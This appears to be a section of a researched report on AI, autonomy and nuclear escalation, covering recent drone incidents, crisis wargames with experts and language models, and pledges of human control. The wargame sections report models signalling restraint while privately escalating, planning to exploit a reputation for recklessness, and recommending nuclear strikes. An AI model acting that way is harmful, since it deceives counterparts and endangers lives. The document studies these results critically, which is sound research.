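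Autonomous weapons could add to the risk by choosing the targets. A program that ranked radars by military value would probably put one shared by conventional and nuclear forces near the top of its list, unless its designers had told it to avoid nuclear systems. The designers might not know which radars served nuclear forces. The misunderstanding could occur at any speed, but a fast campaign might destroy several shared sensors before either government had asked the other what it was doing.

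### Drones in the confrontations of 2025 and 2026

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks inside Russia at air bases that housed long-range bombers. Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but some can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, which is some evidence that a government can tell a conventional attack on forces with both roles from the start of a nuclear attack. This was an unusually easy case, however, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and had an obvious reason to destroy the bombers.

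India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones extensively when they fought in May 2025. The conflict shows that two nuclear powers can use large numbers of drones against each other without starting a nuclear war. But both also used missiles and crewed aircraft, so it is hard to say whether the drones' lack of crews made escalation more or less likely.

A clearer case for signalling came in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland requested consultations with its allies. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland, and neither side launched a military strike on the other. The outcome fits Lin-Greenberg's account, since NATO could defend Poland without killing a Russian pilot. According to Space Daily, he writes in his book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", and the Polish incident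 looks like one of them. The incident also shows why the message can be unclear, since twenty crewed bombers would have been much harder to dismiss as a mistake.

None of these cases is known to have involved opposing machines that reacted to each other faster than people could follow, so they provide little evidence about whether a flash war is likely. They are mostly useful for understanding how governments interpret drone attacks and drone losses.

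American plans for Taiwan could provide a harder test. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month. Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "buys me the time for the rest of everything". The plan would use machines to slow an invasion. It is also a public threat of the kind Zegart describes, since it relies on weapons that put few American lives at risk, although China has drones too.

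The Atlantic Council's report describes a two-day wargame, also called Aquatic Tiger, in which three teams that included former American officials explored how long-range underwater drones might be used in a war over Taiwan. Such drones can stay in position for long periods and are hard to find, but they move slowly and have limited communications, so a commander might struggle to call one off after a ceasefire or a change of orders. If the drone then sank a crewed Chinese ship, Lin-Greenberg's finding of restraint would offer little reassurance, because his players were responding to the loss of a machine rather than the deaths of sailors.

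## Crisis games with human players and with language models

Researchers use crisis games to study how people act when a rival has AI and how AI systems act when they make the choices. Evidence on one question is a poor guide to the other. Experienced officials might respond calmly to a rival's reckless software, and a program might show restraint in a game even though no general would trust it. The human players are usually small groups of experts, while the AI players are language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in writing.

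### Experts facing a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes two tabletop exercises held in early 2023. The 29 human players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. Purple followed a script that became more violent each round, whatever the players did.

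The researchers randomly split the players into two groups whose briefings differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group learned that Purple's AI roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it.

| Round | Purple's action | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts pressure on Orange | None that was statistically significant |
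| 2 | Fires missiles at two Orange bases, killing four Green advisers | None that was significant in targets or nuclear-risk ratings |
| 3 | Strikes Green's satellites, warning radars, bomber bases and ports with conventional weapons | Significantly more forceful military responses when Purple's AI was unknown, but similar nuclear-risk ratings |

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military moves. The average level of pressure was similar whether or not players knew about Purple's AI. Players who knew chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's software to detect these signals. Players who did not know chose more moderate-strength responses to test Purple's abilities and resolve.

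Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might classify the flights as preparations to attack. Some players thought this was unlikely. They reasoned that wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a program trained on past data would not treat the flights as a sign of coming war. This base-rate argument about false alarms holds only if the program's designers have built in a realistic estimate of how rare attacks are.

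From the second round, players also chose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI tended to target the systems that processed information and supported decisions. They hoped to slow the crisis and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. Those who did not know preferred to destroy weapons. Some of them worried that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its algorithms of new information and make bad advice worse.

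Researchers at CSIS warn that an attack that blinds a rival could trigger a "dead-hand" system. For example, cutting communications could help to trigger Perimeter. An attack meant to give people more time could therefore remove them from the decision.

### What 29 players can and cannot settle

CSIS concludes from the first round that AI is not inherently escalatory, but a study this small could easily miss a large effect. Suppose 30% of experts would respond forcefully to a rival whose AI they understood, and 60% to one whose AI they did not. With 14 people in one group and 15 in the other, a standard statistical test would miss that difference more than half the time.

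The significant result in the third round also needs caution. The researchers made at least six comparisons. If these were independent and AI had no effect on any of them, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of participants.

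The experiment's main limitation, which a larger sample would not fix, is that it varied what players knew about AI, not what AI was allowed to do. Purple had AI in both versions, so the researchers could not compare it with a rival that had none. They also did not tell one group that a machine would decide whether to retaliate, as researchers did in the UK survey experiments. Players generally assumed that human leaders were still in charge. They also had time to talk between Purple's moves, so the game could not show whether machines would outpace them.

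The game provides better evidence about one part of a commitment structure, which is what rivals can observe. Horowitz has argued that uncertainty about a rival's autonomous weapons could discourage a first strike. In the third round, players who were uncertain used more force, hoping that a strong conventional response would persuade Purple to stop. This result is compatible with Horowitz's argument, which was about whether to start a fight, because these players were already in one. If the result holds up in larger studies, a government that keeps its automation secret might make its rival more cautious before a war but lose that benefit once fighting starts.

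### An AI weapon that misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger game that came closer to testing delegation. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis in 2026, when many small Chinese militia boats confronted a US aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training.

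Neither difference had a significant effect on what the teams recommended. This is slightly worrying for the false-fire probability, *q*, because one would hope experts would set tighter rules for a less accurate weapon. With only 48 teams, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The president then used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. China escalated in some games and tried to preserve the status quo in others. The teams' next recommendations depended on China's response, so the misfire alone did not determine what happened next.

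Teams that had begun with de-escalatory choices still had a 65% chance of choosing aggressive ones after the misfire, compared with 94% for teams that had begun aggressively. Every game included the misfire, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the aggression it caused. A comparison with an otherwise identical game in which the weapon worked properly would help to answer that.

### The early language-model games

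Two studies from 2024 shaped later research on AI players. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some built up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use.

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each simulate whole teams of advisers in the same Taiwan Strait game that their human teams played. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The more capable models were less like the human experts by this measure.

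When the researchers added to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing at the Chinese boats. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described every adviser as a "strict pacifist" instead of an "aggressive sociopath".

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

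In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes a much longer contest between newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time.

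Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The table gives the share in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Battlefield nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

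In 95% of games, at least one side reached the second level, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes every option from a single battlefield strike upwards. Two of the higher options are threats against cities, which a model could make without having fired anything.

GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. Both of its full-scale attacks in the bottom row occurred because Payne's software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Gemini's one full-scale attack was deliberate.

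The newer models took much more account of who the players were. In 2024, describing advisers as pacifists or sociopaths had made no difference. In Payne's games, Gemini repeatedly cited its assigned leader's unpredictable reputation as a reason for its moves, and all three models tracked whether their opponents did what they had announced. Some of the change may come from Payne's game, which explicitly required these assessments and ran for many more turns.

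### Credibility and deception

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. GPT-5.2 was about as consistent as Claude overall, while Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

Payne calls the deception spontaneous because nobody told the models to mislead each other. But the game required a public signal and a separate private action, which at least made deception an obvious option. The results are good evidence that the models could signal one thing and do another when the game separated the two, but weaker evidence that they would find a way to deceive in a setting without that separation.

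Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 conditional threats. To judge whether the threats had any effect, one would need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats helped if that rate was lower than 27% and backfired if it was higher.

Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. His main example is Claude's game against itself, in which both sides had high credibility, nuclear escalation began by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini had low credibility against itself and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. These three games show no consistent link between credibility and the speed of escalation, and three games are too few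 to establish one.

A better explanation is that the effect of credibility depends on what a rival believes. In games without a deadline, opponents came to expect GPT-5.2 to hold back and took advantage of it. Near the end of one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes after many turns of restraint. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. A nuclear response cannot deter a rival that does not expect it, just as a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret.

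These results are about reputation and do not test the commitment that automation could provide. Every model could change course on every turn, and none could hand the decision to a mechanism it could not stop. A researcher could test this kind of commitment by letting one side activate an irrevocable trigger and seeing whether the other side backs down.

### Why no model made a concession

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The most conciliatory move they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

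The rules may be a simpler explanation for why the models made few concessions. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models were shown which side was gaining, though not the numerical scale. In several scenarios, they were also told that backing down would cost the state its allies or invite further challenges. One briefing included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Human players might have made few concessions under these rules too. Payne had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot separate the models' tendencies from the effect of the rules.

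GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline but won 75% of the games that had one.

The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time available to think, so this result doesn't support the claim that time pressure makes crises escalate. GPT-5.2 could analyse turn 15 as thoroughly as turn 1, but a side losing on the last turn had no later chance to recover. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines also came with different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the deadline.

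### Accidents on the way up

The accidents in Payne's games are relevant to false firing. Once a model chose a nuclear-level option, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps. The opponent saw the resulting action but could not see that it was unintended. About 86% of games included at least one accident.

Payne chose these probabilities, so the number of accidents is not evidence about real weapons. The games do illustrate the danger of stopping just short of full nuclear war. If a model issued a final nuclear warning, one step below full nuclear war, and stayed there for five turns with a 10% chance of an accident on each, the chance of full nuclear war would be about 41%. This risk resembles the one in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", except that the models had not set out to create it.

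GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes near the deadline as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule then turned them into a full nuclear war. After other accidents, some models proposed in their private reasoning to exploit the opponent's belief that they were reckless. A government that did this would give up the chance to explain the mistake, and its rival would have to prepare for more attacks.

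### Hundreds of thousands of short answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, two of the researchers behind the CSIS games, were on the team. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that made some situations sound more threatening. It posed every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

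Half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in these the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Depending on the model, they chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, nearly always the threat. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The country a model was advising affected its answers more than alarming language did. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences that described an existential threat and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the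 eight models, by at most eight percentage points.

Both of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and so did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). It asked nine models to make the last move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | What it had to do | Result |
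|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question | Nuclear threat in 15% of answers, nuclear use in under 0.01% |
| Payne, no deadline | Play for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Play for up to 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | Make one move, with a launch certain to win | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version |

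A long game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question, but that accounts for little of the gap. At a rate of 0.01% per turn, the chance of nuclear use in a 40-turn game would be about 0.4%. Most of the gap must come from the situations, the rules and the instructions. No single figure from these tests can therefore describe how readily GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike.

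Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt for a game that the model was already winning. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Several other models launched almost every time, regardless of language.

### Would a language model make a good trigger?

The case for automation as a commitment device assumes that a machine will do what its owner has announced. Language models fit this assumption badly because their answers vary. In the escalation scenarios, a model asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The tests used a setting that allows random variation, which an operator could reduce, but the answers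 might still change with the wording of a report or the language the model reasons in.

A threat can still work despite some inconsistency, as the example of the disputed province showed, if a launch is sufficiently more likely when the rival crosses the line than when it does not. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark measured that difference. Researchers could measure it with pairs of scenarios that are identical except that the rival crosses a stated red line in one and stops short of it in the other. The model's launch rate would estimate *p* in the first scenario and *q* in the second. A government that wanted a predictable trigger would probably do better with a fixed rule and a few sensors, although those can fail too.

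### From a text game to a weapon

Most automated military systems work very differently from the language models in these games. A ship's defensive gun reacts to radar signals, and Perimeter appears to follow fixed rules. The language models read short written accounts of a crisis and replied in text. They did not have to identify a missile in noisy data or deal with jamming. The games therefore offer almost no evidence about whether an automated weapon would fire at the wrong target.

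These games also do not test the danger of a flash war. In Payne's games, the software waited for both sides before it resolved a turn, so neither could act several times before the other moved. A useful experiment would let two models act continuously while human supervisors tried to follow events and call a halt. Researchers could then change only the speed at which the models act.

The closest match is software that advises people, which is already in use. Jensen and colleagues cite the Pentagon's launch of the AI platform GenAI.mil in December 2025 and a *Washington Post* report from March 2026 that described Claude as central to an American campaign in Iran. Neither example means that a language model has any role in launching nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions.

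The benchmark only partly resembles how a military would use a model, even for advice. A military would give the model its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change the answers. An adviser could also ask for more information or suggest private talks, which the benchmark's fixed options did not allow. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

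The fictional setting may also matter. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game might refuse in a real crisis. It might also fail to recognise a real crisis if an officer described it in the language of a planning exercise.

A language model's recommendation to threaten nuclear war is harmless if every official rejects it, but it could be dangerous if tired advisers treat it as an expert opinion. Learning what leaders would do with such advice would require a game in which experienced officials make the decisions, some with a model's advice and some without.

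## Pledges of human control and the rules each view supports

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Both accounts of automation give a reason to want this, because a person in control can stop a mistake (the speed account) and can still bargain with a rival (the commitment account). Beyond that, the accounts favour different rules, and some rules that reduce one danger increase the other.

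### The two accounts in the debate about an AI race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no country would benefit from rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. One reason it gives is nuclear instability. Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and the victim might eventually threaten force to stop them. AI could reveal where missiles and submarines are. Shorter decision times could cause errors and make hotlines less useful.

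Most of this comes from the speed account and the fear of a disarming strike. Commitment appears in a separate argument about preventive war. They write that a country falling behind has more reason to attack if the leader in the race "will not, or cannot, credibly pre-commit" to not dominating it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race could speed up the automation of warfare until governments let AI decide on nuclear launches. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to do this, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, and the temptation for weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter is a poor precedent if officers made the final decision, as they did according to most accounts. The point about weaker states is stronger and matches Horowitz's expectation about insecure arsenals.

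Rendall and colleagues also write that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, creating opportunities for cooperation and coercive diplomacy. They list this among AGI's possible benefits, although an automated nuclear threat would also be coercive diplomacy. The choice of remedy depends partly on why a government delegates. More decision time might satisfy a government that delegates because it fears being too slow, but not one that delegates to make a threat believable.

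### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the main statements. Several come from meetings on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members review it every five years.

| Date | Statement | Key wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Paper by France, the UK and the US for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
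| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration |
| November 2024 | Joint statement by Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Section 1638 of the US defence act | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in a US law |
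| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" | Statement of policy |
| 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Statement about current practice |

The three wordings cover different stages of a decision. The 2022 paper includes "informing" a decision, so a strict reader could apply it to warning systems and to software that advises a president. Section 1638 is about carrying out the president's decision, so the quoted principle would not stop software from shaping what the president believes. The Biden-Xi statement mentions only the decision itself.

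The United States had sought a promise like the Biden-Xi statement for some time. In 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, asked China and Russia to match the American pledge (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*). The White House published the agreed sentence after Biden and Xi met in Peru, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Neither country seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the agreement as evidence that the two countries could still manage risks together.

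The United Nations General Assembly also addressed AI in the military domain in resolution 79/239. Such resolutions are recommendations, but governments' responses to this one show how much they disagree about wording. Russia called human control "an important constraint" and said a human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. It opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan used that phrase for the principle it wanted all nuclear powers to endorse.

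China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by North Korea. Horowitz expects North Korea to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

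*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the summaries that the Chinese and American governments wrote after Xi visited the White House in September 2026. The Chinese summary included the line "AI must be kept under human control". The American summary announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

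The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a much broader agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

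These two sentences would lead to very different rules. The first would forbid the unsupervised setting on a ship's missile defences, while the second might allow it, depending on what counts as "major". Either would go further than the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. An agreement on conventional operations could also address the danger of a flash war, provided that human involvement meant more than switching the systems on.

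Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Bessent's account was spoken and that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed regulating it globally, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The 2024 sentence is a firmer promise about weapons because both governments put it in writing.

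### Pledges as commitments

A pledge of human control is a commitment, so we can ask who it binds, what would break it and who would notice. The next table applies two of the wordings to four arrangements. The judgements are interpretations, because no government has published a list of what would count as a breach.

| Arrangement | Biden-Xi wording | 2022 paper's wording | Could a rival see it? |
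|---|---|---|---|
| A leader announces a launch system that nobody can override | Probably a breach | Breach | Yes, from the announcement |
| A leader builds the same system in secret | Probably a breach | Breach | Only with very good intelligence |
| Officers in a bunker decide, as most accounts of Perimeter describe | No breach | Probably no breach | Only with very good intelligence |
| Software recommends a launch and the leader approves it | No breach | Open to argument | No |

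The first two entries include "probably" because a leader could claim to have made the human decision when switching the system on. A drafter could rule out this claim by requiring a person to decide after the event that triggers the launch.

A government cannot use an automated system to coerce a rival without telling the rival about it. A ban on automated nuclear threats would therefore be much easier to monitor than a ban on automated launch systems. A secret launch system could still fire by mistake, so rivals are least likely to detect the breaches that matter most on the speed account.

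Noticing a breach is not enough to deter it, because none of the pledges in the table sets a penalty. A leader willing to threaten nuclear war to keep Estonia would probably not worry much about breaking a summit pledge. The pledges may have more influence years earlier, when officials decide what to build. An American official who opposed an automatic launch system could cite section 1638, and Congress could ask why the Pentagon was paying for the system.

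Governments can also drop these promises easily. A new president can replace the Nuclear Posture Review, although the Trump administration's 2026 report kept the promise of a human "in the loop". That phrase is loose, which fits Reiter's finding that leaders leave themselves a way out of their promises.

### How to tell whether a person is in control

Lin recognises that international limits on AI are hard to verify and suggests that states manage the risk partly by imposing limits on themselves. Human control is particularly hard to verify. An inspector could count the officers in a command centre and examine the button they have to press, but could not see whether they had reached their own judgement or accepted the computer's.

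The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires "human operator selection and authorization". Suppose an American president is at the end of the chain that Lin imagined, with only the software's information and a minute left to decide on the one response it recommends. If the president approves, a human has clearly authorised the strike, but it is less clear that a human has selected anything.

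The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what meaningful control could be if leaders need AI to keep up with events. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) criticizes the lack of shared definitions. The phrases Russia refuses to accept are in fact undefined, though its refusal may be convenient for it.

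A government could test its own officers by inserting wrong advice into exercises. An officer who approves everything would miss every error. One who catches half of the errors would have only about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of missing five in a row, so a few tests would usually distinguish the two. An exercise with only correct advice would not distinguish them, because both would approve it.

The results would be much less useful to a rival. The government could warn its officers before an inspection, and it would not want foreigners to learn which errors the officers miss. Even honest results would come from calm exercises, and automation bias may be worse when people are frightened and short of time.

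SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) suggests that future talks specify how much human control is necessary and set clear red lines. The talks could do this by replacing the general phrase with conditions an auditor could check. For example, a rule could require a minimum time for review, a second source of warning that does not pass through the same software, and a way to reject the recommendation without disabling the whole system. These conditions wouldn't guarantee good judgement, but they would rule out the situation in the example, where the president has one minute and one source.

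### Rules that follow from each account

The accounts agree on some measures and differ on others.

| Measure | On the speed account | On the commitment account |
|---|---|---|
| More decision time | Gives people a chance to catch errors | Removes one motive for delegating |
| Better testing | Makes mistaken launches less likely | Could make automated threats safer to issue |
| Hotlines and incident agreements | Help a rival recognise an accident | Cannot stop a machine that has no override |
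| Ban on automated launch threats | Prevents a few dangerous systems | Removes the main danger |
| Limits on delegation | Keep people able to intervene | Keep someone able to bargain |
| Preparation for coercion | Has little effect | Makes automated threats less rewarding |

Measures that give leaders more time to decide are the least controversial. A state might move its missiles farther from a rival's territory, or give up plans to launch before enemy warheads arrive. The second option is hard to accept for a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike. It is easier for states whose weapons would survive, but they already have less reason to launch early.

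Lonergan classifies the new US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. They do not limit either country's AI or provide for verification or enforcement.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a case where such a channel could be valuable. An AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and the victim has minutes to decide whether the other government ordered an attack. The other government could prevent a war by sending a message that nobody did, if the victim believed it. But a real attacker would send the same message. The two governments could make honest messages more believable by using the channel for minor incidents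 first, or by pairing the message with an action visible to the other side, such as recalling all their drones.

A hotline call takes too long to stop two cyber defences that attack each other for ten seconds, but it could stop the governments from escalating over the next hour. Hotlines therefore work best alongside rules that slow the later steps. If one of those steps is an automated nuclear launch, leaders may agree to stop but be unable to prevent it.

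Testing creates a less obvious conflict. In the earlier example of the disputed province, cutting the machine's error rate from 2% to 0.5% turned its owner's average loss into a gain. Testing that achieved this would make a mistaken launch less likely if the machine were already on, but it would also give a government that had rejected the machine a reason to use it. This is a reason to combine testing with a ban on automated launch threats, not a reason to leave weapons untested. The conflict is much weaker for warning software that only advises people.

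Preparing to resist coercion has attracted less attention than hotlines or testing. Allies could agree in advance to treat an automated nuclear threat as a breach of existing pledges, and decide what sanctions would follow. They could also plan ways to help a victim without triggering the system. These preparations would be meant to convince a leader, before he switched the system on, that the threat would gain him little, because defying it once the system was running could be fatal.

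Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would be symbolic, because no leader would give up that decision. He thinks this is why Biden and Xi agreed so easily. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He would rather regulate hypersonic weapons, which he says could cut the time for a decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

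If Singer is right, a ban would do little good but would require little beyond diplomatic effort, since governments would be giving up something they did not want. His evidence from China is limited, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects. His preferred measure would be harder to negotiate, since China, Russia and the United States do want hypersonic weapons. O'Brien's doubts about how much these weapons shorten the warning of an attack apply here too.

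A reader's comment below Singer's article suggests a narrower gap in his argument. Leaders may refuse to let a machine start a nuclear war but accept one that retaliates after an attack, and Perimeter shows that at least one government came close to accepting this. A ban that covered only first strikes would still allow automated retaliation.

### When openness helps a threat

Bessent said the September proposal was about "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The speed account gives good reasons for transparency, because a government that knows how its rival's systems work is less likely to trigger them or mistake a malfunction for an attack. On the commitment account, the same knowledge can make an automated threat succeed.

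In the earlier example of a suspected override, the province was worth 500 to the target, and the machine had a 50% chance of responding. But the target thought the leader probably had a secret switch, so it put the chance of war at only 5% and resisted.

If the threatener proves that there is no switch, the target will raise its estimate to 50% and concede. This disclosure removes a 50% chance of war, but the threatener gains the province. Other governments may then conclude that such machines are worth building.

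What to disclose depends partly on the kind of information.

| Information | Effect on accidents and misreading | Effect on an automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and what triggers it | A rival can avoid the trigger | Stronger |
| Nobody can override it | A rival will not count on a last-minute halt | Much stronger |
| People can override it, and how | A rival has less fear of a mistaken launch | Weaker |
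| An AI system has malfunctioned | A rival can recognise an accident | Usually little change |

Governments could avoid much of the conflict by agreeing to disclose overrides and malfunctions. The US-China incident channel would fall mostly in the last row. A government trying to reassure its rival would benefit from showing that officers could stop a launch, while one trying to coerce its rival would prefer to hide this, so a refusal to discuss overrides would be a warning sign.

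This solution has limits. Details of an override could help an enemy block it or imitate a halt order, so a government might describe the procedure without revealing the codes or locations. A state that fears a disarming strike might also want its enemy to believe that nobody could stop its retaliation. If a state already has an automatic system that it will not dismantle, its rivals need to know what triggers it, even though this strengthens the threat. Keeping a ban on such systems secret has no advantage, so governments could negotiate the ban first and share technical information afterwards.

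### Proposals from 2026

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 article in *Arms Control Today*, Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, calls for the major nuclear powers to make a more formal promise of effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. Their militaries would report regularly on AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. He also proposes that governments stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time and reduce the temptation to automate.

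Kimball also suggests an automated "firebreak", a safeguard in a command system that blocks AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state that installed one would be using automation to promise restraint. The firebreak would work best against a clearly defined action, such as sending a launch order without a person's approval. Software could not easily tell whether a conventional strike on a shared radar would lead to escalation, since that depends on what the enemy thinks. A rival would also need assurance that the owner could not remove the firebreak during a war.

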